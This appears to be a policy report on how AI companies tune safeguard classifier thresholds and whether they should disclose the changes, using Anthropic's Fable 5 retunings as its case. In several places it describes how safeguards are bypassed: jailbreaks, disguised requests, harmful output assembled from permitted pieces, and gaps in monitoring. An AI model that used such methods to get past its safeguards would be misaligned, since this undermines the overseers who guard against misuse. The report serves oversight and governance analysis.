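# Should AI companies publicly disclose and justify changes to deployed safeguard thresholds?

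## What a safeguard threshold is and what changing it does

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get around the training. The companies therefore add safeguard classifiers, automated systems separate from the main model that score requests or answers for danger and act when the score exceeds a set level, called the safeguard threshold. People also use the term more loosely to mean how sensitive a safeguard is. A company can change that sensitivity at any time after releasing a model.

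The classifiers discussed here mostly cover a few fields where a capable model could help someone do great damage, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In these fields, a criminal and a professional doing ordinary work can ask the same question, so the threshold also affects many people who mean no harm.

### From a score to an action

Some classifiers are language models that a company has trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text. Others are probes, much smaller programs that compute one number from the main model's internal activity while it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe gives each request *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, and the company picks a cutoff, τ. The probe flags *x* if *s(x)*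 > τ. With τ at 0.5, a request that scores 0.49 goes through and one that scores 0.51 does not, even if the two are nearly identical.

OpenAI's *Moderation* tool, which other developers can use to screen text and images, returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. In an example from the tool's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. A stricter developer could ignore the flags and reject anything that scores above 0.3 for graphic violence, including this frame. Classifiers can score answers as well as requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier produces a new score after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses the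 cutoff.

The company decides separately what happens after a safeguard flags a request. The safeguard can block the request, send it to a less capable model (a fallback), or let it through and either log it or queue it for a person to read. The same flag can have different consequences in different products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, a flag in the company's apps leads to a fallback with a notice to the user, while a developer using the programming interface gets a block by default.

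A flag may also only trigger a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system in which a probe that uses little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, and the system marked only 0.05% for refusal. This system has two cutoffs. Lowering the first mostly increases computing use, while lowering the second causes more refusals, so readers told only that "the threshold" moved would not know which effect to expect.

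### Two kinds of error

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or reroutes, and a miss is a harmful request that it lets through (statisticians speak of a false negative). Each has its own rate:

- false positive rate = harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests
- miss rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests

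Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no cutoff can separate the two without errors. Lowering the cutoff (tightening) catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it (loosening) does the reverse. With a given classifier and mix of requests, a company can reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cutoffs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed caps. One cap, for instance, allowed a rise of no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Kramár and colleagues instead gave each type of error a weight and looked for the cutoff with the lowest weighted total. A false positive on everyday traffic had a weight of 50, a miss a weight of 5, and a false positive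 on a harmless question about computer security a weight of 2. They say they chose these weights because real attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to interrupt ordinary users. Both procedures are sensible, but the caps and weights are judgements about how much each group's inconvenience matters, not results derived from the data. A company that changed those judgements would move the cutoff without having learned anything new about the classifier.

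Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the safeguard blocks on purpose to reduce misses. One reason for the margin is that a few of these requests may be harmful after all. Another is that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier ends up inside the margin, where the model's answer is unlikely to help an attacker. According to Anthropic's account of the same model's cyber safeguards, the company can widen or narrow this margin, and it chose a wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocking a harmless request inside the margin is a false positive by the definition above, even though the company intended it. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate therefore has to say whether it includes these blocks.

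The rate also depends on which requests are measured. At a single cutoff, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions. At the same cutoff, it missed 8.58% of plainly worded attack requests and 42.46% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a similar difference within harmless traffic, where cutoffs that flagged 1% of prompts from WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another public collection. A promise to keep false positives at 1% therefore means little unless the company says which traffic it used to measure them.

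### Four kinds of change

Moving the cutoff is the simplest change, since the company edits one number and leaves the classifier alone. It works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a classifier that reasons in words before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no scores in between for a cutoff to separate. When held to a 1% false positive rate, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A company that wants a different balance between false positives and missed harmful content has to rebuild such a system.

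Retraining the classifier changes the scores themselves. It is the only one of the four changes that can reduce both kinds of error at once, provided the new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared their new system with its predecessor and found that refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, while the serious weaknesses that hired attackers found fell from about 19 to 5 per million attempts. In earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, a prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and let fewer of the recorded attacks succeed. That comparison may favor the improved version, because the attacks came from people who had been trying to beat the prototype. Retraining does not always reduce both kinds of error. When Anthropic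 retrained a cyber classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026 to close a reported bypass, it also accepted more false positives on routine coding.

A company can also change a safeguard's scope, meaning which requests it should stop. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work that serves both attackers and defenders, low-risk work that serves both, and benign tasks such as debugging. It reserves the right to move items in or out of the prohibited group. Scope can also depend on who is asking. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents test prompts from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, answer 144 for everyone, and answer the remaining 149 only for verified researchers.

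Changes of scope need particular care because they alter what counts as an error. If a company decides that all questions about virology are in scope, the virology students it blocks no longer count as false positives, even though it answers no more of their questions than before. If it drops a topic from scope, it stops recording misses on that topic. Error rates from before and after such a change are comparable only if they are calculated using the same definition of an error.

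The last kind of change is to what happens when a safeguard flags a request. Such a change can leave the scores, cutoff, scope and error rates the same but alter how much an error affects users. If a safeguard flags a harmless request, the sender loses less when a weaker model answers it than when there is no answer. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic switched to this kind of fallback for one of the model's safeguards, which is meant to prevent people from using the model to speed up the development of rival systems. From here on, "recalibration" means any change after launch to how readily a safeguard acts, whether through the cutoff, the training or the scope. It excludes changes to the response, though users may notice these more than any of the others.

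Companies often combine these steps. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguard, the company rewrote the rules on scope and then retrained the classifier on new data that complied with the new rules.

A safeguard's behavior can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their cutoffs fixed while replacing the main model underneath with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, all on publicly available models, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A company in that position could truthfully say it had not changed the threshold, even though its safeguard now blocked about fifteen times as many harmless requests. It would also have missed the problem if it checked only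 a standard measure of how well the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, because that measure hardly moved. OpenAI similarly warns developers that rules based on its moderation tool's scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the tool.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it loosens its classifier.

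| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.75% |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500,000 | about 75,000 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 3 |

Wrongful blocks fall by 85%, which the company can truthfully announce, but misses triple over the same period. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests are for. The change lets through about 425,000 more harmless requests and two more harmful ones. Most people would accept that if the harmful requests were for crude malware, but many would reject it if they were a step towards a pandemic. It also matters who sent the requests that got through. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need dependable answers to most of a long series of questions before a model gave significant help with a weapon that could cause a pandemic, so three stray misses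 are less worrying than a jailbreak that works every time.

The number of blocks alone doesn't show how safe the classifier is, because harmful requests are too rare to change the total much. The classifier blocked 500,094 harmful and harmless requests combined before the change and 75,096 after it, a fall of 85%. If the loosened classifier had missed all 100 harmful requests, it would have blocked 74,999, and the fall would still round to 85%.

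False positives are also easier to measure than misses. A company can sample blocked requests from its logs and check how many were harmless. Misses are harder to find because the classifier did not flag them, and random sampling would be an impractical way to find three among nearly ten million unflagged requests. Companies instead estimate the miss rate by testing the safeguard against known attacks or paying people to try to break it.

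Outside testers run into the same problem when they compare models. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology research prompts, included a control set of prompts that any model should refuse. Seven models refused between 9% and 73% of them, and three others refused 1.3% or less. A low refusal rate on legitimate research is therefore not enough to show good judgement, because the model may refuse almost nothing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both kinds of prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

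### Safeguard thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies also use the word "threshold" in "capability threshold," which means a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A capability threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards, whereas a safeguard threshold is a setting on the safeguards themselves, which a company can change overnight without changing the model.

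A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It sets out capability thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports at intervals, which assess all its models together rather than a single release.

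A model's capability and its safeguard settings influence each other. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks, though it also adjusted the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. But reaching a capability threshold does not determine where the cutoff is set. Anthropic treats Fable 5's underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities and therefore runs classifiers on it, among other protections, yet the definition of CB-1 does not specify a cutoff, an error rate or the width of the margin. Anthropic sets these at its own judgement and can revise them at any time between system cards.

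## How a safeguard classifier is retuned after launch

Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5's safeguards several times in the model's first three months and published accounts of the main changes. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. It expected them to catch some harmless requests and intended to reduce these false positives after launch.

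On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning of a safeguard bypass. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cyber classifier. On August 7 Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, and on September 1 it released Fable 5.1 with revised cyber safeguards.

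Retuning a safeguard classifier follows roughly the same sequence each time. After something prompts the company to act, it revises the classifier's rules, makes new training data, retrains the classifier, picks a cutoff, tests the result, releases it and watches what happens. A mistake can happen at any of these steps, and it often shows only at a later one.

### What prompts a change

Complaints from users push a company towards loosening its safeguards. The day after Fable 5's launch, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards passed the question to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) appeared. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier without announcing it, or the question may have scored close to the cutoff and fallen on the other side the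 second time, and two tries of one question aren't enough to tell which. The complaints continued into the summer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the safeguards had stopped some users' sessions mid-task over harmless requests and that the over-blocking had become a running joke. Protest can also change a safeguard's form. Willison (2026) recorded in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic made a hidden restriction on AI research visible and apologized.

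The July tightening began with a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had elicited only behavior within the safety margin, but still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which was running 19 days after the export controls began.

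Shortly after the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading bypasses of cyber safeguards, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The grade combines four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If the first score is zero, the bypass gets the lowest grade. Anthropic's own evidence indicates that the Amazon technique gave attackers little or nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably rank near the bottom, and the export controls explain the hurry better than the severity of the bypass does.

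Because the scale's first score compares a technique with the tools available at the time, its grade falls as other models catch up. By that logic, a company could reasonably loosen a safeguard once its model offers attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, even if nobody has complained.

Companies also look for misuse themselves. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports the type of any harm it finds, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has uncovered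 large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. Both percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for misuse that both systems miss.

A new model can also prompt a change, as Fable 5.1 did. So can a shift in traffic or an update to the model underneath a probe. Without regular measurement, a company could easily miss the kind of drift that Shire and Kim found.

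Companies hear more about harmless requests that were blocked than about harmful ones that got through, because some blocked users complain, while people whose harmful requests succeed have every reason to keep quiet. A company that relies on outside reports will therefore tend to loosen the safeguard gradually, until it has to tighten it quickly after a bypass report or an incident, when it has the least time to test.

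### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about which content to block and which to allow. Before the August change, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. The new rules allowed everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, along with more of health workers' clinical tasks. They still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for most drug development.

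The rules are hard to write because it is often hard to tell from a request's topic how dangerous it is. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so every exemption gives attackers something to imitate. If an exemption is too generous, complaints and fallbacks both go down, and the change looks like a success. The problem shows up only when testers who know the new exemptions try to disguise harmful requests to fit them.

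Rules also go wrong when they rely on a feature that is a poor guide to intent. Fable 5.1 will help anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, which people write, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, which computers run. In the model's system card, Anthropic reasons that searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique, since attackers may not have the source code, but accepts that the rule will block some people with innocent reasons. The rule can also miss attackers, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

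### Making training data and retraining

The company next turns the rules into labelled examples. For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Over several rounds, it added attacks written by automated red teamers, AI systems that act as attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

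Retraining on such examples can make a classifier too broad. The July classifier had to catch a technique that, by Anthropic's account, involved only routine defensive security work. After retraining, it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not explain why, but the examples of the bypass probably looked much like everyday debugging, and the classifier learned their shared features. A company can detect this problem by breaking its block rate down by type of work and checking whether blocks rose in work that the change was not aimed at.

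Examples of harmless requests are also biased, because people tend to stop asking questions they learn a model won't answer. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so logs from the weeks after launch may contain few of the questions biologists would ask if the model answered them. A classifier tuned on those logs can look accurate until the company loosens it and biologists start asking those questions again.

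The company must also have kept its logs. At launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, partly to find new jailbreaks and identify false positives. In September it began letting eligible business customers use the model with no retention. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Businesses had asked for this privacy, but it probably leaves Anthropic with fewer real examples of how its safeguards affect them.

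A classifier retrained to learn a new boundary may also stop catching attacks that the previous version caught. Developers usually guard against this by keeping every past attack and testing each new version on the whole collection, including attacks unrelated to the current change.

### Choosing the cutoff

A retrained classifier needs a new cutoff because its scores aren't comparable to the old ones. A request that used to score 0.6 may now score 0.3 without being any less dangerous, so the classifier would no longer flag it if the cutoff stayed at 0.5.

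If the company caps false positives, as Sharma and colleagues did, it runs the new classifier on a sample of harmless requests left out of the training data. It then sets the cutoff so that only the permitted share scores above it. With 100,000 harmless requests and a limit of 1%, the cutoff goes just below the 1,000th-highest score. Next, the company counts how many requests in a separate harmful set score below the cutoff. If too many do, it can accept more false positives or revise the training data.

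Retuning needs more care when a safeguard puts a probe in front of a second classifier. In Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard, the final decision depends on both, so retraining the probe can change what the system blocks even if the second classifier stays the same.

Anthropic's diagram of the August change shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the dangerous end, which leaves more harmless requests on the permitted side. Anthropic attributed the improvement to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. That may well be right, but raising the cutoff on an unimproved classifier could reduce fallbacks just as much. Distinguishing between these explanations requires running the old and new versions on the same harmful requests and comparing how many each lets through.

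### Testing both kinds of error

In its announcements, Anthropic says much more about blocked requests than about misses, although the balance improved in September. In the table, a "universal jailbreak" is a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

| Change | Evidence on blocks and false positives | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| June 9: launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty; no miss rate |
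| July 1: cyber tightened | More false positives in routine coding; no figure | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases; no overall miss rate |
| August 7: biology loosened | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A check that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research; no figure |
| September 1: Fable 5.1, cyber | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Top score on a set of harmful examples; several attack tests |

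The launch figure counts sessions, so a conversation with one fallback counts the same as one with twenty. It also doesn't separate correct blocks from false positives. The rate was different for other traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, which combines ten tests. Both figures are correct, but a biologist or a security engineer couldn't use either to predict how often to expect a block.

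The July figure of over 99% applies to one technique, so the classifier's miss rate across all attacks could be higher than 1%. Even that technique may still work if an attacker repeats it. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail to help an attacker, which, if true, matters more than the percentage. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the 99% alongside Anthropic's acknowledgement that false positives had risen, but it had no number for the rise, so readers could not weigh one against the other.

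Anthropic has described the August figure as two different quantities. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing, across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) says the safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 of 1,000 fallbacks came from harmless elementary questions and 100 from professional research, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 235, a fall of 76.5% overall. The two descriptions agree only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks. Readers should not have to guess whether they did, though it is possible given how broad the original classifier was.

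Neither version discusses dangerous requests that the classifier misses. The only public evidence that the classifier still blocked dangerous requests after the August change is the statement that it still "generally" triggers, which would be consistent with a miss rate of 1% or 10%. This is the weakest point in Anthropic's account, because the company justified the classifier's original breadth by the catastrophic harm that misuse in biology could cause.

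The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed between June and August, from Claude Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5. Wrongly blocked users benefited, but error rates don't measure that improvement.

Anthropic also gave two versions of the September figure. Near the top of its announcement, it wrote that the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions can include correct blocks, and Anthropic acknowledged that part of the drop came from allowing searches for vulnerabilities, which is a change of scope rather than a gain in accuracy.

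The definition of "false positive" also changed. In August, Anthropic counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude requests inside the margin. The narrower definition would help explain how the card can report both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives.

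That system card has much better evidence on misses than the earlier announcements. Anthropic ran the safeguards on a set of harmful cyber requests and reported that they "fully saturate" it, meaning they scored at or near the maximum. For defensive coding, it sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had another AI model select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Using older models' traffic avoids the problem of users who have given up asking, though people may bring harder tasks to a stronger model. The result also depends on how well the model that selected the sessions recognizes defensive work.

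A test on which every recent version scores close to 100% has limited value for retuning, because it can reveal a large decline but not a modest one. It also provides little information about disguised requests, which Kramár and colleagues' probe missed about five times as often as plain ones. Small test sets can hide a modest decline too. A company needs about 760 harmful requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, if it tests each version on different requests. With 100 per version, it would expect one miss before the change and three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

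Anthropic also tested the safeguards against attackers who adapt. In one test, an AI attacker could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, see when it had been blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced an exploit by combining material that the policy allows with the work of a weaker model. Under Anthropic's rules, none of these sessions counted as a miss, because each request was permissible by itself. A miss rate calculated per request can't measure harm that someone assembles from permitted pieces, however large the test set.

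Other companies have given less evidence when announcing looser safeguards. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health and would now relax the restrictions in most cases. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems, and said OpenAI had reduced the serious risks and had new tools. His post gave no rate for either kind of error and did not identify which part of the system would change. Readers could see that the restrictions would loosen and why, but they could not judge whether the reasons were good enough.

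### Release, monitoring and rollback

In a cautious release, engineers first run the new classifier alongside the old one without acting on its verdicts. They review the requests on which the two disagree, since those are the ones the change will affect. They then let the new version act on a small share of traffic and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. At this stage they can spot a surge in false positives within hours. The small share is much less useful for finding harmful requests that the classifier misses, since a 1% sample may contain no harmful requests at all. Anthropic's August post does not mention any such intermediate stage.

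The release can fail even if the classifier is good. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

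The same setting had also switched off the logging, so flagged exchanges reached no reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The outcome looks fairly mild, but the company's routine monitoring would not have revealed a worse one. A chart of blocked requests looks the same whether the classifier is off or has nothing to block. A simple remedy is to regularly send known harmful test requests through every route people use to reach the model, and to raise an alarm when one gets an answer.

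Ordinary monitoring is harder to interpret. Blocks may rise in September because students return to biology courses, or fall because attackers have found a way around the classifier. To distinguish such causes from a fault in the new version, a company can keep running the old one on a sample of traffic for a few weeks. If both versions block more, the traffic has changed, but if only the new one does, the new version caused the increase. To find misses, the company also needs a method that doesn't depend on the classifier's flags, such as the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe.

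If the new version turns out badly, the company can restore the old one. People can then resend questions that an overly strict version blocked, but nobody can take back answers the model gave under an overly loose one. That is a reason to demand more evidence before loosening a safeguard than before tightening it, at least where the possible harm is severe.

Sometimes the old version is no longer safe to restore. Once people knew of the Amazon technique, going back to the June classifier would have reopened the bypass. A company can instead widen the safety margin, send a whole subject to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology at launch, or withdraw the model. The June suspension was a response to export controls rather than a planned rollback, but it shows how widely a withdrawal affects users. Every user lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, including the great majority whose requests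 had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

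## What company safety policies and laws require when a safeguard changes

Company safety policies and AI laws mostly impose duties when a company releases a new or more capable model or changes the text of its policy. Recalibrating a safeguard involves neither, so Anthropic had no clear duty to announce its July and August changes to Fable 5 when it made them. However, some of the rules required it to keep records of the changes or might require it to report them later.

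*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent AI model evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how they treat a change to a safeguard. European Union and California rules also apply to all three companies.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Version 3.3 was in force on July 1, when the stricter cyber classifier went live, but none of the five changes in version 3.4 altered the basic duty to report safeguard changes.

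The policy's closest thing to a rule on classifier settings is in its table of capability thresholds. For models that reach CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the kind of system that Sharma and colleagues described. Anthropic says the specifics may change, but it promises to keep its measures at least as robust over time and to publish updates in its Risk Reports.

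It is unclear how much loosening this allows. If Anthropic has to match only its first classifiers, it may have a lot of room. The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues tested had only about a quarter as many serious weaknesses as its predecessor, so that number could triple and still be lower than the old system's. If "over time" means that each version must match the one before, any loosening that makes jailbreaks easier would break the promise. A change of scope is even harder to judge, because a classifier that stops covering a topic can remain just as robust on the rest. A footnote describes this part of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so the detailed rules on Risk Reports probably matter more.

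In each Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the safeguards on every publicly deployed model and discuss how well they work. It must then either keep its practice in line with that description or track and report "noteworthy" changes, generally in the next report. That report must also cover temporary deviations and explain how the changes affected overall risk. Of the duties in the three companies' frameworks, this one applies most directly to recalibrating a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic made the kind of disclosure this duty requires when it reported that its biology classifiers had not been running on contractor traffic. The problem had ended about four months earlier.

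The policy does not define "noteworthy." Some such filter is reasonable, since companies retrain classifiers often and reporting every update would bury the important ones. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its policy page in May (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic expected to update its classifiers regularly as it discovered new jailbreaks. But Anthropic decides which changes count, and how much it has to report also depends on how much it disclosed before. A rise in a classifier's miss rate from 1% to 3% departs from a Risk Report that gave the 1% figure, but not from one that mentioned only that Anthropic runs biology classifiers. A company that wants to avoid reporting changes therefore has a reason to describe its safeguards vaguely.

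The reports can also arrive late. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each covers the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication and need not fully cover later events. If Anthropic loosened a classifier the day after that date, a full account might not appear for about seven months. The policy requires an earlier analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed publicly. It does not require one when Anthropic changes the safeguards on an existing model.

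Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so its coverage date can't have been earlier than July 2. The stricter cyber classifier was already running by then. The biology change of August 7 could fall on either side of the coverage date. If it came after, Anthropic might not have to describe it until the next report, which isn't due until February 2027. The previous Risk Report predates Fable 5, so it contained no description of that model's safeguards that Anthropic could have departed from. On a strict reading, the August report had to describe those safeguards as they stood on the coverage date but did not have to explain how they had changed since June.

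The policy doesn't clearly require Anthropic to cover the July change to its cyber safeguards in a Risk Report. Risk Reports must deal at least with the threats behind the policy's four capability thresholds, and none of these thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Two cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one covers AI that automates research. Anthropic can include other threats.

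When Anthropic does report a change, it can redact details to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to comply with the law. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Few people would object if it withheld the exact cutoff or a list of jailbreaks that still work. Withholding a miss rate is harder to defend, because readers need it to judge whether a loosening was safe. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, values the reports for their transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That is a particular weakness for recalibrations, since outsiders often have no other way to learn of them.

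### Loosening because a rival offers the same thing

Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks implies that blocking a request achieves little if another model will answer it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allow this argument, but under different conditions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) has the most explicit rule. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk. It must first confirm that the release happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

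This clause would make a good model for a broader disclosure rule, since it requires both a public statement and some evidence. But it applies only when OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival. It would not require OpenAI to acknowledge loosening a classifier because users complained or because it believed a new version was more accurate. The clause also concerns the level of protection that OpenAI requires, so if a classifier exceeds that level, OpenAI could presumably loosen it without invoking the clause.

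For other changes, OpenAI's duties arise mainly when it deploys a model. When it makes a major deployment of a model with High capability, it publishes information about the safeguards, with redactions where necessary. Between deployments, the framework applies again if deployment conditions change so significantly that the existing assessment of the safeguards no longer reasonably fits. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and adding significant new features. Switching off a biology classifier would surely be as significant as these, but a modest change to a cutoff probably would not be. Any new assessment would go to an internal advisory group before the public learned anything about it.

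The framework also covers only severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's mental health restrictions. That change fell outside the framework, even though it affected many ordinary users.

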